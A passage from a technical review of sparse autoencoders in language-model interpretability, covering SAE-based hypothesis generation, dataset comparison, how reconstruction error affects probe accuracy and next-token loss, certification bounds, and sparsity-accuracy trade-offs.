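Marks is less interested in discovery, and estimates that finding unanticipated problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. Marks sees more value in cases where the concept is known but no data isolate it. In one experiment, a classifier had to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. Marks and colleagues removed the influence of gender by switching off latents that a person had judged to be about gender. A dense gender probe would have needed biographies in which the two were not correlated. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than Marks had thought. Another reader doubted that the problem would arise often, given enough effort to collect suitable data.

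One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that SAEs resemble clustering algorithms and could help generate hypotheses, but that it was unclear whether they did so better than methods that require fewer resources, a question researchers can test.

### From latents to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, compared an SAE method with three alternatives. The same five researchers wrote *Position*, so the main evidence for the distinction comes from the people who proposed it. Their method, HypotheSAEs, works as follows:

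1. Turn each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and train a TopK SAE on the embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough to leave exactly 20 of them.
3. Show a language model texts that activate each latent strongly and texts that activate it weakly, and ask for the concept that separates them.
4. Have a second language model mark which texts in a separate test set contain each concept, and check whether the concepts predict the outcome there.

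The third step can go wrong if the description does not match the latent. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the described concept. For an outcome Y between 0 and 1, define

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|,

which is the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate the latent and texts that don't. S(Ẑ) is the same difference for the described concept. Movva and colleagues prove that

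|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)).

Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept. Suppose a latent is active on 5% of headlines, S(Z) is 0.30, and precision and recall are both 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so the description must have a difference of at least 0.195.

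Real descriptions are often too inexact for this guarantee to help. On restaurant reviews, the best of ten descriptions of a latent typically had an F1 score of only 0.79. Precision and recall at that level would allow an error of at least 0.21, which is larger than all but one of the significant effects the team found for headlines. The evidence for a hypothesis therefore has to come from the fourth step.

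The three datasets were pairs of Upworthy headlines for the same article, Yelp restaurant reviews, and speeches from the US Congress. The task was to predict which headline got more clicks, the review's star rating, and the speaker's party, respectively. One alternative method, BERTopic, groups similar embeddings into topics. Another, NLParam, trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. A third, HypoGeniC, gives a language model labelled examples and prompts it for hypotheses. The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses were significant on the test set, and how well all 20 together predicted the outcome.

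| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (AUC 0.69) | 15 (R² 0.76) | 15 (AUC 0.70) |
| BERTopic | 1 (AUC 0.62) | 12 (R² 0.65) | 10 (AUC 0.64) |
| NLParam | 5 (AUC 0.66) | 11 (R² 0.58) | 8 (AUC 0.65) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (AUC 0.65) | 12 (R² 0.78) | 5 (AUC 0.68) |

Of the SAE method's 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. On the speeches, the SAE method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with $0.19 for BERTopic, $11 for HypoGeniC and $70 for NLParam.

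The counts make the hypotheses look somewhat better than they are. One significant finding about Congress, on speeches that discuss economic growth, reflects a difference of one percentage point between the parties. Several of the restaurant hypotheses are variations on rude staff. HypoGeniC also predicted the ratings slightly better, although some of its hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating.

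The comparisons with earlier research are more convincing. Word sequences that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of the SAE method raised this to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after controlling for the word sequences. For headlines, Movva and colleagues started from five hypotheses that other researchers had found with a language model and checked with human raters. Adding 15 hypotheses of their own raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

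Other researchers have since built on the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds controls to the second-step regression for variables the researcher already knows about. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), written for economists, uses an SAE trained on an outside corpus and applies formal statistical tests to the many concepts it provides.

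### Comparing whole collections of text

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used latents to explore datasets with no outcome to predict. Smith and Nanda are co-authors, although their DeepMind team had given SAE research a lower priority. Nanda had already told Marks that most of the promising applications were in discovery.

The team ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents, and took each latent's maximum activation across the tokens. They use the SAE only to read the text, so the documents can come from any model or from people.

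To find differences between two collections, they looked for latents that were active in many more documents of one than of the other. They tested the method on film descriptions of known genres and on answers written in known tones. A language model rated how similar the top five latents were to the true difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same), and the average scores for the two tests were 0.75 and 0.8. They then compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often. Asking a language model to find such differences directly cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it proposed were smaller on average.

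To test whether latents could reveal unexpected correlations, they hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others discussed baseball rules in slang. Pairs of latents that were often active together revealed the planted patterns. A language model that read the same texts found the patterns only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

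SAE latents can group texts differently from dense embeddings without grouping them more cleanly. Clustering on dense embeddings sorted solutions to school maths problems by subject, such as money or time. Clustering on only the SAE latents about step-by-step reasoning sorted them by style, separating solutions that use "first" and "then" from those that use "so" and "since". A language model given only the cluster descriptions correctly assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions in each of the three SAE clusters, compared with 42%, 94% and 98% for the dense clusters.

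The team also tested search, using queries about how a text is written. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. Across six datasets, the SAE generally matched or beat the alternatives, and combining it with the strongest of them worked best. Park and colleagues had found that search worked worse with SAE latents than with the original embeddings, but their queries were about subject matter, which those embeddings are designed to match.

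In the most practical example, Jiang and colleagues examined the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. Latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts often appeared alongside a latent for "hope" in the answers, because a set of maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The team then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, particularly for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding problems. The language model they used for comparison missed the pattern.

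Language models judged many of these results, and the team itself designed the difference-finding methods it used for comparison. But the Tulu-3 finding does not depend on either, because anyone can check whether the model produces the phrase.

### Faults in the probing datasets

Some of the clearest discoveries were about the datasets researchers had used to judge SAEs. One of the 113 tasks uses CoLA, a set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but predicted the labels with an AUC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical but that look wrong. The team had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. That figure is probably only a rough estimate of the error rate, since native speakers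 had disagreed with only 13% in an earlier check.

On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent matched the language models' judgments more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe matched them more often than a dense one. All three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse on the sentences with undisputed labels. It was less likely to reproduce errors in the training labels, but it was no better overall at identifying grammatical sentences.

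Another task was to tell AI-written text from human writing. One latent had an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In the dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts more often ended with a space. Since the probes read only the last token, they could score well without detecting anything else about the writing. Similarly, a latent for strings of numbers reached an AUC of 0.78 at identifying headlines published during Barack Obama's presidency.

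Smith and colleagues found formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They think they could have found these differences without an SAE, given more time.

Dense probes can reveal such problems too. Kantamneni and colleagues flagged the dubious CoLA labels using logistic regression. When they ran their dense probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Marks accepts that results like these make the SAE findings less impressive, but considers this way of reading a dense probe to be interpretability as well.

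The researchers had used SAEs to find both problems before trying dense probes, though, so their experiments show that a dense probe can confirm a known fault, but not how often someone using only dense probes would notice one. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that a dense probe gives a single direction, which may mix several influences, while an SAE can separate them into latents that often already have descriptions.

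### The loss this view accepts

None of this evidence shows that latents keep the predictive information in the activations. *Position* even attributes the poor probing results to the fact that a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original. A reconstruction need not lose information about every label, but Peng and colleagues clearly accept that some information is lost.

Movva and colleagues measured the loss in predictive performance at each step of their method. On the speeches, the full code predicted the outcome about as well as the embedding, and accuracy fell only when they reduced 4,096 latents to 20. On the restaurant reviews, the main loss came from replacing latents with written descriptions, which lowered R² by 0.06. On the headlines, the full code's AUC was already 0.08 lower than the embedding's. The SAEs for headlines had only 288 latents, but larger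 ones did no better, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train them on.

On headlines, the SAE method also had its largest lead in significant hypotheses, with 15 against 5 for the next best method. A code can therefore lose a good deal of predictive information and still be the best available source of hypotheses.

The loss still matters for discovery. Testing each hypothesis on new data removes false ones, but it cannot recover a concept that the latents fail to represent. A researcher looking for a few new ideas about headlines may accept this. It is more serious for someone searching a model for dangerous behaviour, because the concept they most need to find may be one the SAE left out.

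## How reconstruction error becomes lost accuracy

An SAE's effect on probe accuracy depends partly on what its reconstruction error e contains. If e contains nothing that a probe uses, a probe on the reconstruction x̂ loses no accuracy, however large e is. Explained variance doesn't capture this because it depends only on the size of e.

### Why explained variance cannot settle the question

Replacing an activation x with its reconstruction x̂ changes a linear probe's score by w·e, where w is the probe's direction and e is the reconstruction error. Only the part of the error along w affects the score, whereas explained variance counts errors in all directions equally.

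Suppose all the information about a label lies along one direction, which holds 1% of the activations' variance. An SAE that replaced the component along this direction with its average and reconstructed everything else perfectly would explain 99% of the variance, but a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ would do no better than chance. Another SAE could lose 30% of the variance without changing the probe's score on any example, if the loss were entirely orthogonal to the probe's weight vector w.

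SAE training encourages the first kind of failure. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) analyses the incentive in an idealised setting, where each activation is a sum of separate concept components and the errors for different concepts are uncorrelated. Let Eⱼ be the energy of concept j, meaning the average squared length of its component, and let ρⱼ be the share of that energy the SAE captures. The reconstruction loss is then

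Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 − ρⱼ).

If one concept has an energy of 50 and another has an energy of 1, raising the captured share of the first from 96% to 98% lowers the loss by 1, the same amount as raising the captured share of the second from 0% to 100%. Real concepts overlap, and a trained SAE doesn't divide its reconstruction neatly between them, so the formula describes a pressure on training but doesn't predict what a particular SAE will drop.

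### A worked example

Most SAEs will neither keep a label's direction perfectly nor drop it completely. To see what happens in between, suppose the dense probe's scores follow a bell curve within each class, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two class averages are 3 apart. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score then has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of √2, so

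AUC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Suppose the SAE now shrinks this direction to 0.8 of its original scale and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The class averages are then 2.4 apart. The spread within each class is still √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1, so the AUC falls to Φ(2.4/√2), or about 0.955. The probe now ranks 45 pairs in every thousand wrongly, up from 17.

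The noise does all of this damage. Shrinkage alone would reduce the distance between the classes and the spread within them by the same factor, leaving the classes three standard deviations apart. A retrained probe would multiply its weight by 1.25 and make the same predictions as before. More generally, if the SAE shrinks the direction by a factor s and adds noise of size n, the classes end up

3/√(1 + (n/s)²)

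standard deviations apart. Only the ratio of the noise to the remaining signal matters.

The table compares four SAEs in this example. We assume that the classes are equally common, that the label's direction holds 1% of the total variance, and that each SAE shrinks towards the average. All but the SAE in the last row reconstruct everything outside the label's direction perfectly.

| What the SAE does | Explained variance | AUC of a probe on x̂ |
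|---|---|---|
| shrinks the label's direction to 0.8 | 99.96% | 0.983 |
| shrinks it to 0.8 and adds noise of 0.6 | 99.85% | 0.955 |
| replaces it with its average | 99% | 0.5 |
| keeps it but loses 30% of the variance elsewhere | 70% | 0.983 |

The SAE with by far the lowest explained variance ties for the best AUC, and two SAEs whose explained variance differs by only one percentage point give a perfect result and a useless one.

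A real SAE always produces the same reconstruction from the same activation, so its error is not random. The error along w can look like noise because it depends on the rest of the activation. For example, the dictionary direction of an unrelated latent may have a small positive component along w, so the probe's score changes whenever that latent is active. Or a relevant latent's value may be close to its threshold, so the decoder adds its direction for one example and omits it for a very similar one.

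A retrained probe can sometimes undo such damage. If the unrelated latent also affects other directions of x̂, the probe can use those directions to estimate how active the latent is and subtract its effect. The AUC of 0.955 is therefore for a probe that uses only that one direction, and a probe on all of x̂, or on the code z, could do better.

### Better reconstruction without better probes

An experiment by Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, is consistent with this explanation. They replaced the encoder's fixed activation function in existing SAEs with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, shared by all latents. They then fine-tuned each SAE while holding its L0 roughly constant.

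For one ReLU SAE on the small model Pythia-160m, with 16,384 latents and about 160 active at a time, this cut the squared reconstruction error by 35%. But the average accuracy of full-code probes across eight text-classification datasets only rose from 93.69% to 93.71%, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points on every dataset.

In the Gaussian example, the trainable function starts as a ReLU and develops a jump near zero, which Yin and colleagues interpret as a correction for the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes. A retrained probe can already correct for uniform shrinkage by rescaling its weights, which may explain why it gains little when the SAE makes that correction.

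Other reasons are possible, though. Some tasks were nearly saturated, with one already at 99.96%. The comparison also included no dense probe, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a better reconstruction could have restored.

Probes can also improve while reconstruction gets worse. The SAEs that Poduval and colleagues trained on Pythia-1.4B explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance, depending on L0, while ordinary SAEs explained 82.3% to 90.2%. At an L0 of 40, probes on five latents reached 87.9% with the new SAEs and 84.9% with the ordinary ones. This advantage had almost disappeared at an L0 of 320.

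### Linear and nonlinear error

If the size of the error says little about labels, its structure might say more. Engels and Smith examined this structure by trying to predict the error from the activation. They collected about 247,000 activations from a language model, used 150,000 of them to fit the best linear map B from x to e, and tested it on the rest. They did this for SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out a constant offset, the map splits the error into two parts:

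e = Bx + n.

Bx is the linear error, and the remainder n is the nonlinear error. The linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the total error's variance, depending on the SAE. This share was smaller for SAEs that were wider or used more latents per activation.

Shrinkage alone does not explain why a linear map can predict the SAE's error from x. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the reconstructions were only too short, the error would be a scaled-down copy of x, and a linear map could predict it perfectly. But the predicted error Bx would then have a cosine similarity close to 1 with x, and Engels and Smith found a similarity of only about 0.5.

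They think the linear error contains many directions the dictionary has not yet learned, and the nonlinear error contains fewer. In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. A new SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear error. The latents from the linear part also scored about five points higher on an automated interpretability test. All three differences are consistent with this view, but the last two are modest.

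Engels and Smith kept each SAE's dictionary and searched for a better code for every activation, with the same number of active latents. The better codes reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Training on a single domain did make a larger share of the remaining error nonlinear in the medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues.

### What a linear error means for labels

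It is tempting to conclude that a linearly predictable error must contain usable information about labels that the SAE has lost. Rewriting the equation shows why this doesn't follow:

x̂ = (I − B)x − n,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose n is zero. If the matrix I − B is invertible, a retrained linear probe can compensate for it exactly, and the error costs nothing. The probe loses a label only if I − B reduces the label's direction to zero, as it does when the dictionary lacks that direction and nothing else in x̂ stands in for it.

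The error is therefore perfectly linear whether the SAE shrinks a direction by a fifth or drops it entirely. Shrinking the direction does not harm a retrained probe, but dropping it removes everything the probe needs. A high R² for predicting e does not distinguish these cases.

In the Gaussian example, the error along the probe's direction is 0.2 times the activation, minus the noise. If no linear function of x predicts the noise, 27% of this error is linear. That part does no damage by itself, but it can make the noise more harmful. If the SAE shrinks a direction to 0.05 of its original scale, noise of only 0.05 matches the signal's remaining spread, and the AUC falls to 0.933.

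The length of the error is even more predictable, and Engels and Smith found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Errors are therefore concentrated on particular kinds of input, and a probing dataset may contain many such inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the model's usual data often have larger reconstruction errors. An SAE's explained variance on general web text may therefore overstate how well it reconstructs activations on legal contracts or clinical protocols.

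### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Researchers also measure an SAE's error by its effect on the language model. They replace x with x̂ at one layer, run the remaining layers, and compare the next-token loss with that of the unmodified model. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

For small errors, the change in loss is approximately

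L(x̂) − L(x) ≈ −g·e,

where g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of x. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, uses this approximation to explain how an SAE can reconstruct most of the variance and still damage the model. The error may be small overall but lie in directions to which the loss is very sensitive.

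By the same reasoning, the loss is a limited measure of whether an SAE keeps label information, because the loss depends on the part of the error along g, while a probe depends on the part along w. An SAE can preserve next-token prediction but lose information about a label that has little to do with the next token, or it can keep the label information even though next-token prediction gets worse.

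The loss is also a harsher test than a retrained probe, because the model's later layers were trained on x and aren't refitted to x̂, so they can't rescale a direction that the SAE has shrunk. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the better reconstruction reduced the rise in loss from 0.258 to 0.141, even though the accuracy of the retrained probes hardly changed.

Engels and Smith used substitution to compare the two parts of the error. In SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to x̂ and measured how much of the rise in loss disappeared. Each part removed a share of the rise roughly proportional to its size, though the linear error may have removed slightly more than its proportional share. So the model uses information in the nonlinear error, even though no linear map predicts that error from x.

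Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once, giving each SAE the activation from an unmodified run. Explained variance again ranked the SAEs in the wrong order, since theirs explained less variance than ordinary ones but led to a lower loss at every L0. At an L0 of 320 the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. When later SAEs instead received activations altered by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better at very low L0 and theirs did better from an L0 of 160 upwards.

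### Ninety-eight per cent of the loss

Raw losses are hard to interpret, so many researchers report the share of the loss recovered:

(L₀ − L(x̂)) / (L₀ − L(x)).

Here L₀ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. This replacement usually raises the loss a lot, which makes the denominator large and a high score easy to reach. If the loss is 2.5 for the intact model, 3 with the SAE and 12.5 with zeros, the SAE scores 95% even though it raises the loss by a fifth.

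Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in 2024. They estimated how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million latents and recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula. With its reconstructions in place, however, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. The compute figure is a better guide to how much the SAE degrades the model, because its reference point is a working model, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost on any particular label.

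### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

Also in 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors are worse than other errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to lie along directions especially important to the model.

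The comparison favored the random points too much, because random steps are equally likely in every direction, while activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so a random step of length ε typically moves only about ε/√768, or ε/28, along any one direction that matters.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic steps. For one baseline, they stepped in the direction of the difference between two random vectors generated with the same pattern of variation as real activations. For another, they used the difference between two real activations other than the one they were changing. An earlier baseline had stepped from the original activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original and exaggerates the effect.

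At layer 6, the realistic steps changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did. At other layers, they also generally matched the effect of the SAE errors more closely than random steps did, but how closely varied a lot. It is therefore no longer clear that SAE errors are pathological, although the differences between layers remain unexplained.

If a label lies along a direction in which activations vary a lot, treating the SAE error as evenly spread noise could greatly underestimate the error's effect on a probe. In 4,096 dimensions, evenly spread noise would have only about 1/64 of its length along the probe's direction, while a real SAE error could have much more.

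### When good scores mislead

Work from 2026 describes more ways an SAE can look better than it is. The research log contains a comparison of TopK SAEs for the middle layers of two Pythia models, with eight latents active per token.

| Measure | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| Total variance per token | 227 | 4,131 |
| Squared error per token | 44 | 161 |
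| Average length of e relative to x | 51% | 58% |
| Rise in next-token loss | 66.0% | 76.5% |

The larger model's activations have about 18 times as much variance, so an error nearly four times as large is still a small percentage of that variance. Almost all of the variance lies along a single direction. On a typical token, the error is more than half as long as the activation, even though the explained variance is 96.1%.

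The log is not enough to conclude that larger models lose more, because the uncertainty intervals for the rise in loss overlap and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. With ten times as much training data and 32 active latents, the order reversed, and the loss rose by 10% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one. Explained variance can also be insensitive to changes in the loss. When the smaller model's eight-latent SAE was trained on 50 million tokens, the rise in loss halved to 33%, but explained variance only increased from 80.7% to 86.3%.

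A dictionary can also keep changing after its reconstruction loss stops improving. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, in a small transformer, the loss stopped improving by epoch 20, while dictionaries from different random starts kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs.

Next-token loss can also mislead because it sometimes falls when x̂ replaces x. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports this for its own SAEs. It splits the error into a part within a subspace relevant to next-token prediction and a part orthogonal to it, and attributes the lower loss to the removal of the orthogonal part.

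This is compatible with the data-processing inequality because the later layers, like a linear probe, can use only some of the information they receive, and removing irrelevant material may help them. But an SAE that improves next-token prediction in this way could also remove all the information about a label that has no bearing on the next token.

### Certifying an SAE

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a formal guarantee about an SAE's effect on next-token prediction. They first collect all the latents that become active on a calibration set of text. They then bound the original model's average loss on new text:

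R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη.

R(M) is the loss of the original model, and R(h) is its loss with reconstructions built only from the collected latents. The term ε is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model with unrestricted reconstructions. The term η is the probability that a new text needs a latent outside the collection, and Δ is the most the loss could then change. The full certificate estimates these quantities from a sample and adds a margin for sampling error.

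The certificate is informative if the bound is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability. For Llama-3-8B, that loss is 16.97 bits, and the original model's loss is about 5.3 bits. The table gives results for SAEs at four layers. The last column is the bound for an unlimited test sample.

| Layer | Loss with SAE | Average difference in loss | Same top token as original | Lowest possible bound |
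|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 bits | 10.4 bits | 1% | 26.29 bits |
| 16 | 10.7 bits | 5.4 bits | 18% | 17.05 bits |
| 20 | 8.7 bits | 3.5 bits | 36% | 12.52 bits |
| 30 | 6.2 bits | 0.9 bits | 67% | 7.17 bits |

No amount of test data could make the certificate informative at layer 16 or the three earlier layers tested. The SAE at layer 20 can pass, even though it changes the model's most likely next token almost two-thirds of the time. Passing only requires beating a uniform guess, which is a very low standard, so the bound itself is more useful than knowing whether an SAE passes.

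Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found two reasons for the improvement at later layers. The reconstructions there are closer to the original in their immediate effect, and the remaining layers amplify the errors less. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 small, so it may depend on the model and SAEs. They also applied the same TopK rule to every SAE, whatever rule it was trained with, which may have made some reconstructions worse.

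The certificate covers only next-token loss, not labels or the interpretability of latents. Later layers can amplify reconstruction error, but this doesn't affect a probe that reads x̂ directly, so an SAE at an early layer could fail certification and still support accurate probes.

### Probing the error itself

Researchers can train a probe on the error e to test whether the discarded part matters for a label, but a higher score on e can accompany a smaller loss of information. In the Gaussian example with shrinkage but no noise, e is a copy of the signal at a fifth of its size, so a probe on e has an AUC of 0.983 even though the SAE has lost no information. When the SAE also adds noise, x̂ is missing information, yet the probe on e has an AUC of only 0.749.

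A better test is whether a probe that already has the SAE's output, x̂, improves when it is also given the reconstruction error, e. With shrinkage alone, x̂ gives an AUC of 0.983, and giving the probe e changes nothing. With noise, x̂ gives 0.955, and giving the probe e restores the full 0.983, because the noise cancels when the probe adds the two.

For a probe on the code, the test compares z alone with z and e together. Since x = Dz + b + e, any linear probe on z and e has an equivalent linear probe on z and x. Researchers can therefore run the test by giving the probe the original activation x alongside the full code z, without computing the error e.

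The extra input adds thousands of weights to the probe, which can lower test scores when data are scarce. One control is to shuffle the errors so that each example gets another example's error. The probe then has as many weights as before, but the added numbers contain no information about the label. If the true errors help and the shuffled ones don't, the SAE has discarded something the probe could use, or has at least made it too hard for the probe to extract from z.

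A more powerful classifier can help distinguish between those possibilities. If a nonlinear classifier on z alone closes the gap, the code contained the information in a form that the linear probe could not use. If the gap remains no matter how flexible the classifier or how large the training set, the information is probably missing from z. The test should also include shifted data, because Smith and colleagues' reconstruction probes for harmful intent lost far more performance there than on ordinary data.

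Bricken and colleagues came close to this test with their bioweapons classifiers, when adding the error classifier's prediction to the latents let them perform as well as the activations. They suspected leftover shrinkage, but with unlimited training data it could not produce that improvement, because it would only duplicate what the latents already provide. With limited data it could, since one ready-made prediction is much easier to use than thousands of separate latents. Repeating the experiment on many labels with increasingly large training sets would show which explanation is right. The gain should shrink as the data grow if it comes only from easier learning, and persist if the latents are missing information.

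## How sparsity and readability trade against accuracy

When a probe on a few latents does worse than a dense probe, the shortfall has two parts. Writing A for accuracy,

A(dense) − A(k latents) = [A(dense) − A(full code)] + [A(full code) − A(k latents)].

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by using the SAE, and the second is the accuracy lost by keeping the list of latents short enough for a person to read. For the concentration of light in the neutrino model, using the SAE lowered R² by 0.09, and using only one latent lowered it by another 0.46. Many comparisons report only the sum of the two losses.

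### Three budgets

A probe on latents is limited by the SAE's L0, the number of latents it reads (k), and its precision, meaning whether it reads each latent's value or only whether the latent is active.

L0 affects a probe even when k is small. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, the average latent is active on 0.4% of activations. If a probe used 20 such latents and they were active independently, all 20 would be zero on about 92% of activations, and the probe would give them all the same score. With an L0 of 640, the share falls to 45%. Real probes do better because they select latents related to the label, but they still can't distinguish between activations on which all their selected latents are zero.

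Pooling over tokens loosens this limit because a latent then only needs to be active somewhere in the text. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, probes on 20 latents were 8 to 18 percentage points more accurate when they used averages over many tokens instead of only the last token.

Precision matters most for a single latent. If a latent is active on a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones, and the probe ignores its value, the AUC is

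(1 + p − q)/2,

which is also the balanced accuracy. An on/off latent therefore can't rank examples any better than it sorts them into two groups.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in tests of several dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on the 113 tasks of the MIT study. One baseline counts a latent as active when its estimated probability exceeds one half. With one latent, this baseline's AUC and accuracy agree to three decimals at every dictionary size, and both are 0.761 at the smallest. At that size, an SAE with continuous latents had almost the same accuracy, 0.767, but a higher AUC, 0.798. The dictionaries differ in other ways too, so precision may not explain the whole gap.

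Reducing each latent to on or off should matter less when a probe uses many latents, because a weighted sum of on/off values can still rank examples finely, but the evidence is mixed. Gallifant and colleagues got good results from binarised full codes, whereas binarising made the probes of Kantamneni and colleagues worse. Shen's probes for clinical trials also use only the presence or absence of latents.

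### From one latent to a hundred

Delisle and Tan compared accuracy at several values of k with that of a dense probe. They trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 64 and four latents per activation dimension on the middle layers of language models. The probes classified film reviews and Amazon reviews as positive or negative, news articles by topic (four classes) and short messages by emotion (six classes). The probes used averages over up to 64 tokens for both latents and activations, so pooling gave neither an advantage.

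The table gives the average accuracy over the four tasks for five of the eight models. The dominant direction is the one along which the activations vary most.

| Model | Dominant direction only | 20 random latents | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 38.2% | 47.8% | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.7% | 46.8% | 56.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
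| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4% | 45.5% | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.7% | 46.7% | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.8% | 47.1% | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

Averaged over all eight models, the SAE probe falls short of the dense probe by 26 points with one latent, 6 with 20 and 2.3 with 100. The choice of latents also matters, since 20 picked at random from the same SAEs do about 30 points worse than 20 selected ones.

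The scores for single-latent probes look worse than they should because two of the tasks have more than two classes. Suppose a latent is active on every sports article and on nothing else. A probe on that latent gets the sports articles right but has to give all other articles the same label, so with four equally common topics it can't exceed 50% accuracy.

At 100 latents, the remaining gap is 1.0 to 1.4 points for the three smallest models and 2.1 to 4.2 points for the other five. The larger models also have larger dictionaries, so 100 latents are a smaller share of the code. Delisle and Tan did not fit full-code probes, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap comes from the SAE.

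Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, which can put most of the variance along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction holds 99.9% of the variance, but a probe trained on it alone barely beats the accuracy of guessing, about 35% if the classes were equally common. Removing the direction leaves the dense probe's accuracy at 86.3%.

### One to five latents on 113 tasks

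Vafaii and colleagues also ran the 113 tasks on the public Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These are all yes-or-no tasks, which makes them a fairer test of a single latent. The table gives accuracy for selected dictionary sizes and L0 values.

| Latents in dictionary | L0 | 1 latent | 2 latents | 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 22 | 73.4% | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| 16,000 | 176 | 76.8% | 78.9% | 81.3% |
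| 131,000 | 20 | 72.8% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 131,000 | 264 | 78.1% | 79.4% | 81.4% |
| 1 million | 19 | 70.3% | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| 1 million | 207 | 77.9% | 79.2% | 81.0% |

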